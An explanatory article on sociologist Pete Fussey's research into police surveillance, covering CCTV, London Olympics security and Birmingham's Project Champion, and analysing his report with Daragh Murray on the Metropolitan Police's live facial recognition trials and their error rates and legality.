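# Pete Fussey: sociologist of surveillance and police facial recognition

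## Who is Pete Fussey, and how did his career develop?

Pete Fussey is a British criminologist and sociologist who studies how police forces and security agencies use surveillance technology and how this affects people's rights. He heads the Department of Sociology, Social Policy and Criminology at the University of Southampton. His best-known work is a July 2019 report, written with the human rights lawyer Daragh Murray, on trials of live facial recognition (LFR) by London's main police force, the Metropolitan Police Service ("the Met"). LFR cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software immediately compares them with a police list of wanted people. Before studying facial recognition, Fussey spent about fifteen years researching older forms of surveillance, mainly street cameras and security for the London Olympics. In 2025, he and Murray published a book on facial recognition with Oxford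 University Press.

### Education and posts

Pete Fussey took a BA in History and History of Art in 1996, then an MA (1998) and a PhD (2005) in Criminology, according to his University of Essex staff profile, *Professor Peter Fussey*. His doctoral thesis was about closed-circuit television (CCTV), particularly the local officials who decided to install it. The library record for the thesis, Fussey's *Installing CCTV* (2004), lists the university as Bucks New University and the year as 2004, one year earlier than the profile. He probably submitted the thesis in 2004 and received the degree in 2005, since he described it as "recently submitted" in his article *New Labour and New Surveillance* (2004). In the same article, he thanked Chris Crowther of Sheffield Hallam University for supervising it. By then he had a post in the School of Law at the University of East London.

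The University of Essex employed Fussey from September 2010, according to *Improving the oversight and regulation of advanced digital surveillance*, a case study it submitted to the UK's 2021 national research assessment. He was a Senior Lecturer in Criminology in May 2012, according to CCCB's speaker biography, *Pete Fussey* (2012), and Professor of Sociology by 2014, according to another short biography, *Pete Fussey* (2014). During these years he worked on a £1.2m project about terrorism in crowded places and a £1.7m project about how well Britain's energy and transport systems would withstand climate change. He also co-wrote a criminology textbook and studied child trafficking in the EU with Paddy Rawlinson. He became a director of the Surveillance Studies Network, which, according to The Conversation's *Pete Fussey*, runs the journal *Surveillance & Society*, where his early CCTV papers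 had appeared.

Fussey seems to have moved to Southampton in the second half of 2024. The university set a deadline of 8 April 2024 for applications to head the department and held interviews on 1 May. An early version of his university profile, *Professor Pete Fussey*, listed the Oxford book as still due for delivery that autumn.

When Fussey moved from Essex to Southampton, he remained co-director of the Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy (CRISP), which joins surveillance researchers at four universities. St Andrews, Edinburgh and Stirling have stayed members throughout, and Southampton has replaced Essex as the fourth. He also edits a Routledge book series on surveillance. According to the University of Southampton's current *Professor Pete Fussey* page, his recent writing connects social science with literary criticism, especially on Franz Kafka, and he has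 another book in production with New York University Press, *The Empty Watchtower: Counterterrorism after 9/11*, written with the anthropologist Mark Maguire. It was due in mid-2026, but as of early December there is no sign that the press has published it.

### The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project

No title on Fussey's Essex publication list includes the words "human rights" before 2019. They first appear in the results of the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project (HRBDT), which began at Essex in October 2015 with a grant from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the UK's public funder of social science. Essex's Human Rights Centre housed the project, and the University of Essex's *Viewing the risks of advanced AI through a human rights lens* names Cambridge and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights as partners. Its staff came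 from computer science, criminology, economics, law, philosophy, political science and sociology.

HRBDT's researchers asked how data technologies affect human rights in general, whereas earlier arguments about digital surveillance had tended to focus on privacy, meaning who holds information about a person and on what terms. A camera over a demonstration may reveal nothing that a marcher would call private, yet some people may stay at home because of it, which damages freedom of assembly. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activity, such as protest, because they fear being watched. A focus on privacy can also miss discrimination, since a system can protect everyone's data equally well and still make more mistakes about one group than another. The project looked for benefits too. The University of Essex's *Human Rights, Big Data and Technology* includes among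 its examples the use of data to find forms of discrimination that would otherwise stay invisible. The project's four themes were surveillance, health, humanitarian work, and the law of regulation and remedies.

Fussey helped to write the proposal. Under the plan in the University of Essex's *Threats and opportunities of ICT and Big Data to human rights* (2015), he was to co-manage the whole project and lead one of its three empirical strands. That strand was to cover data-driven surveillance in the US, the UK, Brazil, India and Germany after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass interception. He became the project's research director and led its surveillance work, while Lorna McGregor, then director of the Human Rights Centre, was co-principal investigator. During this period, the Met invited him to review its LFR trials.

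Accounts of the project's funding differ by more than a million pounds. The figure is £4.7m in Essex's 2021 case study, in the University of Essex's *Emerging Surveillance Technologies* and in the Southampton profile. In his Essex profile it is £6m in one place and about £5m in another. According to the University of Essex's *London launch of landmark human rights and big data project* (2016), the ESRC gave nearly £5m and the university added £1m of its own. The total was therefore probably £6m, although all of it is credited to the ESRC in the Essex profile. The end date also varies, from September 2021 in the case study to March 2022 on the project's own page and 2023 in both profiles.

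### Collaborators

Fussey produced most of his larger works with co-authors, and their individual contributions partly explain the form those works took.

Murray brought the expertise in human rights law. He belonged to Essex's Human Rights Centre and School of Law when he and Fussey studied the Met's trials, and in the same year they published an article on how human rights law should treat the bulk monitoring of communications data. They later worked with African colleagues to interview people in Uganda and Zimbabwe about the chilling effects of surveillance there. In 2021 Murray won a fellowship of more than £1m to study how AI-assisted government decisions affect individual development and democracy, according to YERUN's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of a democratic society?* (2021). He is now at Queen Mary University of London and still publicly criticises how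 police forces adopt these tools. Without legislation, he told Storer in *Who governs police AI?*, "the police are testing AI tools on the public".

Jon Coaffee studies urban security, or how planners and police build protection against attack into cities. He and Fussey wrote the 2011 book *Securing and Sustaining the Olympic City* with Gary Armstrong and Dick Hobbs. Fussey and Coaffee later examined "resilience", a city's capacity to withstand shocks, and how policies made in its name increase surveillance.

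Fussey and William Webster share an interest in who makes the rules for surveillance cameras and who enforces them. In *The Diffusion, Regulation and Governance of CCTV*, Webster (2004) argued that the spread of cameras and the growth of rules about them were a single process, so neither could be explained without the other. Ten years later, he and Fussey were external advisers when a scrutiny panel of the States of Jersey, the island's parliament, reviewed camera surveillance. In 2023 they published a review of British camera policy.

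Webster is now the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, but Storer reports that he has no control over where or how police use facial recognition, and that the code of practice he advises on belongs to the Home Secretary. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* that he warned in November 2026 of Scotland's "perilous position" over police use of the technology.

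### Advice to regulators and the United Nations

Fussey spent years working for the office that Webster now holds. Tony Porter, then Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversaw openly sited public cameras in England and Wales. He asked Fussey to lead the human rights strand of a national strategy, one of eleven strands. The University of Essex's *Essex Professor to play key role in developing the national strategy* (2019) announced the appointment in April 2019, though Porter later dated it to 2018. Fussey kept the role until 2023. He planned to consult civil society groups, lawyers and camera operators, then form a panel of experts and settle on a set of core principles.

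Porter later wrote that Fussey's research had "a significant influence" on the national guidance about facial recognition that his office issued to police forces. His statement is somewhat weaker evidence because he wrote it in a testimonial for Essex's 2021 case study, and the national assessment rewards universities for showing that their research had effects. But he also named the four sections of the guidance where he thought the influence was strongest, which makes his claim more credible and allows anyone to check it.

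A different watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), oversees covert surveillance by the intelligence agencies and more than 600 other public bodies. Essex and IPCO held a series of workshops that brought together intelligence officers, members of the UN Human Rights Committee, and critics of the agencies, including the campaign groups Liberty and Amnesty International. They discussed the bulk collection of communications data, the sharing of intelligence with foreign agencies, and the complaint that nobody is publicly accountable for approving warrants. Lord Justice Fulford, the commissioner at the time, wrote that the workshops had informed how his office evaluates "necessity and utility". Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much changed as a result.

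His United Nations work concerns protest. He took part in expert consultations in Geneva and Nairobi for the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association. The rapporteur's 2019 report on those rights in the digital age cites Fussey and Murray's work on chilling effects. Fussey has since co-written UN human rights standards on how police may use technology at protests, and guidance on putting them into practice.

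### How live facial recognition works

Before switching on any camera in an LFR operation, the police choose a set of face images, called the watchlist, against which the system will compare passers-by. Who goes on it is a matter of policy. Cambridgeshire Police, which began using LFR in Cambridge in autumn 2026, includes people wanted for offences, people with outstanding warrants and high-risk offenders under court-imposed requirements, according to McMillan (2026) in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*.

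Officers then point cameras at a street or a station entrance. The software finds each face in the video, measures its features and converts the measurements into a string of numbers called a biometric template. It compares that template with the template of every face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 1. The system raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold the police have set. Raising the threshold reduces the number of strangers flagged by mistake but lets more wanted people go undetected, and no setting removes both kinds of error.

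An alert means only that the software has found a resemblance between two images. Officers then compare the images and judge whether the alert is credible enough to stop the person, a step called adjudication. If they think it is, officers in the street approach the passer-by and try to identify them. Nobody can learn whether the software was right until then. In Cambridgeshire, the system automatically deletes the faces of people who cause no alert, and police delete images linked to an alert within 24 hours.

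According to McMillan's figures, police scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of 579 and 577 people during two six-hour operations in Peterborough in May and June 2026. That amounts to roughly 33 million comparisons. Police got ten alerts and confirmed nine. The failure rate of one in ten alerts shows how far an officer should trust an alert, while the rate of one in 56,534 faces shows the risk to an average passer-by. Neither rate counts the people on the watchlists whom the cameras missed.

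In retrospective facial recognition, police investigating a suspected crime already have a picture of a suspect, from a doorbell camera for example, and search a database of custody photographs for the same face. Live facial recognition (LFR) instead processes the face of everyone who passes the camera, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to look for.

### The three-part test

Human rights law therefore applies to the whole crowd, not just to the person officers stop. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects private life (Article 8), expression (Article 10) and peaceful assembly (Article 11). When a public authority interferes with these rights, it must act in accordance with the law, have a legitimate aim and show that the interference is "necessary in a democratic society".

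To be "in accordance with the law", a measure must have a legal basis that the public can find and understand, and that is precise enough to limit officials' discretion. The absence of a prohibition is not enough. For live facial recognition, this means asking which rules determine where the cameras go and who may be on the watchlist, and how much officers can still decide for themselves on the day.

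A legitimate aim is rarely hard to show, since the Convention's list includes public safety and the prevention of crime. Necessity is harder to show, because the authority must demonstrate a pressing social need, not just usefulness, and the harm to rights must be proportionate to the benefit. A court will want to know whether less intrusive means would have worked, how many people the police scanned for each person they were seeking, and whether anyone stayed away for fear of the cameras. Those are largely questions of fact that statutes alone can't answer, and a sociologist who has watched the officers at work can help to answer them.

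The tests are cumulative, so even a system that identified every wanted person in a crowd without error would breach the Convention if no adequate law governed its use.

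## What did he learn from street cameras and the London Olympics?

Long before the Met invited him to watch its facial recognition trials, Fussey asked officials how they chose and used ordinary cameras. He began with the people who ordered street cameras in two English towns, then studied security for the 2012 Olympics and a counterterrorism camera scheme in Birmingham.

### Street cameras

When Fussey did his doctoral research, sociologists had two main explanations for the spread of CCTV in Britain. Neo-Marxist writers saw cameras as a tool for keeping poor people out of the places where others shop. Followers of the philosopher Michel Foucault compared the cameras to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates behave because a guard might be watching. Both groups wrote mostly about cameras that were already running, while Fussey wanted to know how they came to be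 installed.

He studied two places and gave them invented names. "Metropolitan City" had more than 300,000 residents and more than 120 public cameras, while "Industrial Town" had about 100,000 residents and 64 fixed cameras. In each, a partnership of police, council and other local bodies set crime policy, as the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 required. *An interrupted transmission* (Fussey, 2007) drew on 39 interviews with members of these partnerships, as well as minutes, consultation papers and funding bids. His 2004 article used the same fieldwork.

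He found that money from central government was the biggest influence. The Home Office offered £153m for cameras between 1999 and March 2002, and its grants paid to install every new public scheme in both places. When a bid failed, nobody installed the cameras. The grants also let the Home Office steer local policy, for instance by setting aside about half the money for residential areas.

The grants did not cover running costs, and several schemes collapsed as a result. Industrial Town won £187,000 to expand its network by a fifth, then lost the money when local businesses broke written promises to pay £1,500 a year each. Traders in one part of Metropolitan City refused to pay about £10 a week. They said the cameras would record fights after closing time and that shutters protected their shops better. These cases count against the theory that business interests drove the spread of cameras.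 Fussey also found no pressure from camera manufacturers, though earlier research had described it as an important force.

The partnerships had to consult residents, and Fussey found that residents nearly always asked for either cameras or more police. But the consultations were often poor. Industrial Town asked residents to answer yes or no to the statement "I would support the installation of two CCTV cameras". It then won a grant with a bid reporting that 99% were in favour. Officials who were short of time relied on people who came to meetings, so they tended to miss young people, some ethnic minorities, and gay and lesbian residents. Earlier research had found that camera operators were especially likely to watch the young.

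Cameras also had uses that didn't require them to film anything. One partnership put up dummy cameras to show residents that it was doing something about crime. An official in Metropolitan City thought applying for cameras was as valuable as having them, because it brought neighbours together. Fussey called these uses "presurveillance" and noted that little research showed they worked.

Some officials sought cameras they did not believe in. One of the main people requesting them for a residential part of Industrial Town told Fussey they would make no difference to burglary. In Metropolitan City, the senior police representative went nearly five years without knowing that one estate had a camera scheme. The scheme eventually fell into disuse.

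Fussey's two articles are not fully consistent. In 2004 he wrote that cameras had almost unanimous support in both partnerships and met no significant opposition from policymakers. In 2007 he described significant disagreement within both partnerships and said that most officials had reservations. The most likely explanation is that officials had private doubts about the cameras but seldom tried to block them, because a popular scheme with its own funding helped a quarrelsome partnership agree on something.

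The study covered only two places, so it cannot show how common any of this was, and it relies heavily on officials' accounts of their own decisions. It also did not measure whether cameras reduced crime. It does show fairly convincingly that evidence about crime reduction had little to do with the decisions, because neither partnership used evaluations of CCTV when choosing it, despite official claims that policy followed "what works".

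### The London Olympics

The Olympics brought a much larger security operation to an area that already had residents and problems of its own. In *Laminated Security for London 2012*, Coaffee, Fussey and Moore (2011) wrote that cities have had to include security planning in their bids since the 1970s. They were especially interested in the threat of terrorism in crowded places and in how measures against it change the surrounding city. In a separate chapter on London's plans, Fussey and Coaffee argued that security for large events was becoming a fairly standard "model" or "blueprint" with surveillance as a central feature, particularly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

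A standard security plan may not suit a particular city. In *(In)security and the re-ordered Olympic city*, Fussey contrasted the variety of terrorist threats to the Olympics with the sameness of the security programmes against them. London also faced disorder unrelated to terrorism. In August 2011, a year before the Games, organisers were rehearsing while other parts of the city saw rioting on a scale not seen for 30 years. Fussey and Klauser considered the rehearsals and the riots largely separate, but mentioned them together because researchers who study sporting events concentrate on fenced, artificial spaces and can forget the contested city outside.

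The Games had several organisers. Under the Home Office's *Olympic Safety and Security Strategy*, a directorate inside the Office for Security and Counter-Terrorism managed the security plans but depended on other agencies and departments to carry them out. A separate Government Olympic Executive oversaw the Games as a whole and answered to Parliament. Fussey interviewed and observed members of the main security agencies, as well as activists who resisted the operation.

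The Olympic security planners professed a common purpose, which included protecting sponsors' access to customers. Fussey (2015), in *Command, control and contestation*, found that in practice they disagreed about how to control the area and what the control was for, and that their efforts sometimes contradicted each other. In the same neighbourhood, some measures excluded people, while others regulated their behaviour or tried to influence or reassure them. If he is right, it's a mistake to explain Olympic security as one coherent project, whether of corporations or of the state. His earlier work had led him to a similar view of street cameras.

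In his June 2012 article, published before the Games opened, Fussey observed that officials kept describing local people as the inheritors of an Olympic legacy, and predicted that the legacy would include new controls, some of them permanent. In November 2012, an article in E-International Relations reported that the security fence still stood across the Lea Valley and that the police could still disperse people from special zones. The upgraded camera network was also available for purposes unrelated to the Games. The fence is weak evidence of permanence, since the authorities planned to lift some of its restrictions the following year. The cameras are better evidence, because a city that has paid for a network has little reason to take it down.

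In Sports Criminology's *Olympic Claims* (2012), the external examiner of Fussey's PhD replied to his article, agreeing with much of it but setting out to challenge some points. The examiner wrote between the Olympics and the Paralympics, and admitted spending much of the previous few weeks happily watching sport.

The promise of a legacy also gave planners a reason to combine security with rebuilding. *Resilient planning for sporting mega-events* describes how London's bid merged the two aims under the heading of "resilience". Coaffee and Fussey (2015), in *Constructing resilience through security and surveillance*, call the wider trend "security-driven resilience". By this they mean that governments increasingly plan for all kinds of shocks, including floods and epidemics, mainly with terrorism in mind, while describing security measures in the gentler language of resilience.

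They trace three stages in Britain's response to terrorism. After September 2001 the state fortified likely targets with barriers and cameras. After the London bombings of July 2005 it gave more of the work to councils and community groups, who were supposed to prevent people from becoming terrorists. Later it asked businesses and ordinary residents to take responsibility for their own preparedness. The earlier stages continued alongside the later ones, so the government could ask a community for help while another part of the state treated the same community as a threat, as happened in Birmingham.

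### Project Champion

In 2007 the counterterrorism unit of West Midlands Police wanted to follow suspects in two largely Muslim parts of Birmingham without officers driving in after them. The police had recently foiled a plot by men in the city to kidnap and behead a Muslim soldier. They planned Project Champion, a ring of cameras around each area that would record the vehicles going in and out.

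Sara Thornton, then chief constable of Thames Valley Police, later investigated the scheme at the force's request. In *Project Champion Review*, Thornton (2010) found that the timing was partly due to the budget. A national police fund for counterterrorism was about to underspend and return money to the Home Office. Officers in Birmingham saw an opportunity and secured a £3m grant in March 2008. Fussey's two towns had acquired their street cameras in a similar way, with the available money shaping the choice of solution.

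The local contribution is less clear. Coaffee and Fussey write that the city council agreed to contribute £500,000. A police authority report from February 2008 records an agreement in principle. But according to Thornton, no partner paid anything, and the council's chief executive later said nobody had mentioned a contribution at his briefing.

Sources also disagree about the number of cameras. Coaffee and Fussey count 290, of which 150 could read number plates and another 72 were covert, hidden in street signs and other fittings. Thornton lists 38 ordinary CCTV cameras, 49 covert cameras, and number-plate cameras covering 106 lanes of traffic. Her lower figures may partly reflect counting lanes instead of cameras, since several cameras could cover one lane, but that does not explain the gap in covert cameras. UK Human Rights Blog's *Legal challenge to surveillance of Muslim areas* (2010)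 reported that the scheme provided three times as many number-plate cameras as the city centre had.

Fussey (2013), in *Contested topologies of UK counterterrorist surveillance*, used Foucault's later ideas about security to explain what was new about the surveillance in Birmingham. The cordons around London's financial district protected a valuable place from dangers outside, whereas the Birmingham police treated the people inside the ring as the possible danger. They planned to monitor residents' journeys without restricting their movement.

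#### What the police told residents

Thornton's review is damaging mainly because it quotes the police's own minutes. In January 2009 senior officers agreed to prepare a narrative for the project that "must include high crime areas". At a February meeting, two assistant chief constables said that "they wanted a storyline on which to hang the project", and attendees decided to keep the counterterrorism unit's badge off all documents. The logo of the Safer Birmingham Partnership, the city's community safety body, took its place.

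Local politicians did get some warning. In April 2009 the police told a group of councillors that the cameras would make residents feel safer and attract small businesses. One councillor, Salma Yaqoob, objected that people would see the scheme as targeting Muslims. The officer in charge replied that he would be lying if he said it had no counterterrorism benefit, but said the benefits for crime prevention and reassurance were far greater. Between November 2009 and February 2010, residents received leaflets and newsletters that described such cameras as "proven to reduce crime and anti-social behaviour".

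The technical plans did not support this. All images from the ordinary CCTV cameras would go to the counterterrorism unit. When installation finished, local police stations would have had no means of viewing the images or staff to monitor them. Data from the visible number-plate cameras would reach a national police database, but nobody had planned how to use it against local crime.

Thornton and Fussey interpret this somewhat differently. Thornton considered whether the talk of crime reduction was a cynical cover, but put more weight on bad management: senior officers intended to share the cameras but never changed the plans to make it possible. Coaffee and Fussey think the police added the crime argument afterwards because it was more acceptable than labelling two neighbourhoods as sources of terrorism. The minutes about the storyline and the badge support their reading, though officers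 may have wanted both to hide the cameras' purpose and to reduce crime. The council's chief executive remembered an early briefing that was explicitly about terrorism, so the partnership's claim that the police had kept this purpose from it is also incomplete.

#### Exposure and removal

Contractors began installing the cameras in January 2010. The first protests came from Moseley, a more affluent district nearby, where residents thought the new poles were ugly. When residents asked the Safer Birmingham Partnership about the poles, its representatives did not know how many cameras there were or where the police had put them. Local councillors and a campaign led by Steve Jolly pursued the matter, and on 4 June *The Guardian* reported that the cameras were tracking Muslims. Liberty threatened to take the police to court.

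The police agreed to cover the visible cameras with bags, but not the hidden ones. At a public meeting on 4 July, they promised to halt the project and commission an independent review. They had not ordered an assessment of the project's effect on equality until mid-June, and the assessors found no record of any consultation.

Thornton found "very little evidence" that the police had considered whether the scheme complied with the law. Nobody had prepared procedures for authorising surveillance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 or assessed the effect on privacy. Birmingham City Council's *Project Champion Scrutiny Review into ANPR and CCTV Cameras* (2010) acknowledged that "things did go wrong", and the council concluded the cameras should be removed. The police dismantled the network in mid-2011, saying they had never switched it on.

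They sold 53 of the cameras to other forces for £1 each, to help with Olympic security. Some of the equipment went to London, where the Games took place in an area with one of western Europe's largest Muslim populations. In 2013, after courts convicted several Sparkbrook men of planning a suicide bombing, the Birmingham MP Khalid Mahmood called for a replacement scheme. The failure of Project Champion is not evidence for or against his argument, because the cameras never operated and nobody can know from them whether they would have caught anyone.

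### Looking past the stated purpose

Fussey discussed the Olympics and the Birmingham scheme together in a conference talk, *Security, Surveillance and Space* (2014). The talk drew on ethnography, meaning long observation of people at work, and on two years of interviews with counterterrorism practitioners. For the Birmingham research, he also attended training courses and briefings normally closed to outsiders, and obtained funding plans through freedom of information requests.

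In all this work, Fussey treats the official reason for a system as one piece of evidence, then looks at who paid for it, who receives the images and who had no say in it. An evaluator who accepted the claim that Project Champion would reduce crime would have waited to see whether burglaries fell. Tracing where the images went would have shown much sooner that the local police had no screen to watch them on.

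A weakness of this approach is that Fussey had far better access to officials than to the people they were watching. In the street camera study he interviewed only members of the partnerships. In Birmingham, he and Coaffee describe interviews with police, civil servants and camera managers, and they take their quotation from an angry resident from a BBC report. They can therefore document in detail how the police lost people's trust, but can say much less about what it was like to live inside the ring, or whether anyone stopped visiting a mosque or a friend because of it.

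## What did he and Daragh Murray find in the Met's facial recognition trials?

Between June 2018 and February 2019, Fussey observed the last six of the Met's ten deployments of live facial recognition on the public, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The force had earlier used it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017, at the 2017 Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Whitehall, and at the docks in Hull, where it was helping Humberside Police. Fussey and Murray (2019) reported in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* that only eight of 42 alerts had proved correct, and thought a court might well find the trials unlawful.

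### How they studied the trials

The Met invited the review, and the ESRC paid for it through HRBDT. Fussey followed each deployment from the officers' briefing to the debriefing, which usually took place the next day. He mostly watched the control room, where officers decided what to do about alerts, but also spoke to the teams in the street. Murray led the legal analysis, using the Met's own documents. They also interviewed regulators and two campaign groups involved in legal challenges to police use of LFR, Liberty and Big Brother Watch. The Met never refused a request to speak to staff. It received a draft and chose not to use its right of reply.

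Because they arrived after the fourth deployment, they could not examine in detail why the Met had decided to test LFR in this way. They left the technical evaluation to the Met's own team and agreed on a common set of statistics with it. They wrote that they were drawing no conclusions about police use of LFR in general, but their warning that such use might be unlawful without explicit legislation would apply to any force.

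The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) called their work the first "independently-funded academic report" on a British force's use of LFR. An earlier independent study, by Bethan Davies, Martin Innes and Andrew Dawson of Cardiff University, had evaluated South Wales Police's trials in 2018. The Home Office paid for most of those trials on the condition that they be independently evaluated. Fussey and Murray described the Cardiff evaluation as the study most like their own.

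### Counting the errors

The system raised 46 alerts during the six deployments. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before the street teams were in place and one caused by a boy walking past the cameras a second time. This table, compiled from their records, shows what happened to the other 42.

| Place | Eligible alerts | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd | Stopped: wrong person | Stopped: right person |
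|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers tried to stop 26 people and reached 22 of them. Eight of those 22 (36%) were correctly matched to the watchlist. That figure reflects the officers' judgment as well as the software's accuracy, because officers had already rejected the alerts they did not believe. The eight confirmed matches were 19% of all 42 alerts.

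Journalists often took the 19% figure to mean that the other 81% of alerts were wrong. Information Security Buzz, crediting Sky News and *The Guardian*, reported that four out of five people identified by the system were innocent. But identity checks proved only 14 of the other 34 alerts wrong. Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people officers let pass or the four who disappeared. Many of those 16 alerts were surely errors, including two in which the software had matched a passer-by with someone of the opposite sex. But officers could also be wrong to reject an alert. In Romford, the control room dismissed one as not credible, but the street team stopped the person anyway and the match was correct. The checks establish only that between 33% and 81% of the alerts were wrong.

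"Innocent" is also misleading, since the software compares faces and does not assess guilt. It wrongly matched one person in Soho who turned out to be wanted for a different offence, and correctly matched a 15-year-old boy in Romford who was no longer wanted.

After the findings became public, Duncan Ball, the Met's deputy assistant commissioner, told The Register (2019) that the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone of this report". He also said that the deployments had identified wanted offenders, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The Met preferred to divide errors by faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%, reported by Verdict as one mistake in every 1,000 cases.

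The Met's measure is useful for planning, because at a rate of 0.1% a force can expect about ten false alerts for every 10,000 people who pass. But it is a poor guide to whether LFR is worth using, because a system that never raised an alert would have a perfect score. Fussey later illustrated the measure with a system that makes 100 errors in 100,000 faces, and gave its accuracy as 99%. The correct figure is 99.9%, so the measure makes the system look even more accurate than he wrote.

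Officers can use the share of alerts that are wrong to judge how far to trust an alert, but that share depends on how many wanted people happen to walk past. If none do, every alert is false, however good the software is.

The Cardiff evaluators used another definition, counting an alert as false if officers judged it wrong. Under that definition, 16 of the 42 London alerts (38%) were false. This is the least satisfactory of these measures, because it counts as correct the 14 alerts that led officers to stop the wrong person.

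Some of the errors arose because the Met set the system's threshold at 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. MCTD, a technology research centre at Cambridge, notes that a later study of the Met's system found very few false positives at 0.6 or above. Of the 37 eligible alerts that Fussey and Murray recorded in Soho and Romford, only nine scored 0.60 or above. Six of the nine were correct, one was wrong, and officers rejected the other two. A threshold of 0.60 would probably have spared eight of the nine people wrongly stopped, but the system would have missed two of the eight people it correctly identified. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the Met could have avoided many of its mistakes without new software.

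### The presumption to intervene

At every briefing, the Met told officers that an alert did not prove anyone's identity. But Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers who were unsure tended to stop the person. Officers acted on all five eligible alerts in Stratford, and all five were wrong. They first rejected an alert about halfway through the third deployment Fussey observed.

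The way officers made decisions is better evidence than the number of stops, because they may honestly have found 26 of the 42 matches convincing. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still discussing whether the match was credible, and every time they did this, officers tried to stop the person. At the second Romford deployment, it became policy to intervene when officers in the van disagreed.

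Handheld devices, which were meant to let street officers double-check the control room's decisions, added to the problem. They received alerts at the same time as the control room and also displayed possible matches that scored below the threshold. Street officers never used them to reject a stop the control room wanted, but did use them to stop people the control room had decided to leave alone. At the second Romford deployment, street officers made the final decision to intervene at least five times, and in three of those cases they stopped the wrong person.

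One was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where he was visibly distressed. An identity check showed that the match was wrong. The control room also judged the alert not credible, but only after officers had stopped him.

Officers often had very little time to assess an alert. In Stratford they stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a person who triggered an alert reached them within seconds. When officers stood further away, the control room had longer to think but was more likely to lose the person. Radios failed at two deployments. On the coldest day of the winter, staff had to direct colleagues to a woman in a black coat with a fur hood, a description that could have fitted many people. Fussey and Murray argued that the police should position cameras and officers to allow time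 for judgment, even if this made people harder to catch.

Acting quickly did sometimes work. In Soho, an officer left the van to stop someone while a colleague was concluding that the match was wrong because of an age difference. The match was correct, the only one confirmed that day. Officers also became somewhat more willing to reject alerts as the trials went on, so inexperience may partly explain what Fussey saw. Briefings that praised the technology probably made officers more inclined to trust it. One officer described it as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

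### Unclear and outdated watchlists

The Met said its watchlists contained people who were "wanted", which could mean that a court had issued a warrant for their arrest or only that the police wanted to question them. Most entries came from the Met's database of warrants. Some officers told Fussey they had also added names directly from crime reports, which can include unfiltered statements by victims and witnesses. Others in the Met disputed this, and Fussey and Murray did not settle who was right.

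The lists also grew, from 306 people at the second Stratford deployment to 2,401 at the first Romford one. The results show no clear relationship between the length of the list and the number of alerts, though some planners had expected longer lists to produce more. The system raised five alerts with a list of 489 people in Stratford and five with a list of 2,226 in Soho.

Staff had to copy details by hand from several databases, so every list was out of date before the cameras were on. They compiled the Soho list nearly two weeks in advance, although the Met had promised to review its lists within two days of each deployment. The Met dropped this promise before Romford. Outdated entries led to two of the eight correct matches. One was the 15-year-old boy, whose case the justice system had already dealt with. The other was a man listed for serious violence who said his case was over. Officers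 found that he was now wanted for malicious communications and arrested him, though this lesser offence would probably not have put him on the list.

### Avoiding the cameras

The Met treated live facial recognition as surveillance by consent and put out signs and leaflets. Consent means little if people cannot refuse, and how easily they could refuse depended on the place. In Romford they could avoid the cameras by crossing the street, but in Stratford they had to walk for an extra 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground station. One morning in Soho, people passed through the cameras' view before they reached the sign.

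People who avoided the cameras could attract suspicion. At Stratford, officers were told that turning back was not suspicious in itself, but also that it showed LFR was disrupting crime. In Soho they were told to consider stopping anyone who seemed to be avoiding the cameras on purpose, and in Romford they could use their discretion. Police said they had stopped nobody for this reason in Soho, although Big Brother Watch disputed that. In Romford, police arrested four people after seeing them avoid the cameras, despite far smaller crowds.

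The first Romford deployment led to eight arrests, but only two followed alerts from the main cameras. Police arrested three other people for drug offences after two of them ran down a side street on passing the signs and the third avoided the van. These offences were unrelated to the violent crime that the Met had used to justify the cameras. Another person hid their face, and a handheld device then identified them as wanted for a serious offence. Police also fined a man £90 for a public order offence after he covered his face and a confrontation followed. The arrests took up so many officers that the Met ended the trial early.

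### Research mixed with live policing

In Romford, declining to take part in the Met's trial could lead to a police search, whereas people have a right to refuse to join a medical trial. Fussey and Murray attributed this conflict to the Met's decision to do research during real police operations, mostly on people who had not volunteered.

The Met had a clear plan for measuring how well the software worked, but Fussey and Murray found none for deciding whether LFR was useful to the police. The times and places of deployments did not always fit their stated purpose. According to briefings in Soho, serious violence was concentrated at weekends between 11pm and 4am, but the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday from about 8am to 4pm. For the second Stratford deployment, police cited crime in parts of the borough some distance from the shopping centre where they put the cameras.

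The Met had practical reasons for this. It wanted to test the cameras in daylight and avoid taking officers away from busy night shifts before Christmas. These are good reasons for a technical test, but they weaken the claim that scanning the public was necessary to fight violent crime. German authorities had tested LFR in Berlin with a watchlist of volunteers. The Met also ran a volunteer trial in April 2019, after the public deployments, and its evaluators said it taught them little about policing. Even so, Fussey and Murray saw no sign that the Met had considered using volunteers before it began the public deployments.

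### The legal argument

They applied the three-part test to the trials. They had no serious objection to the Met's aim, but argued that the trials were probably not in accordance with the law and might well fail the requirement of necessity.

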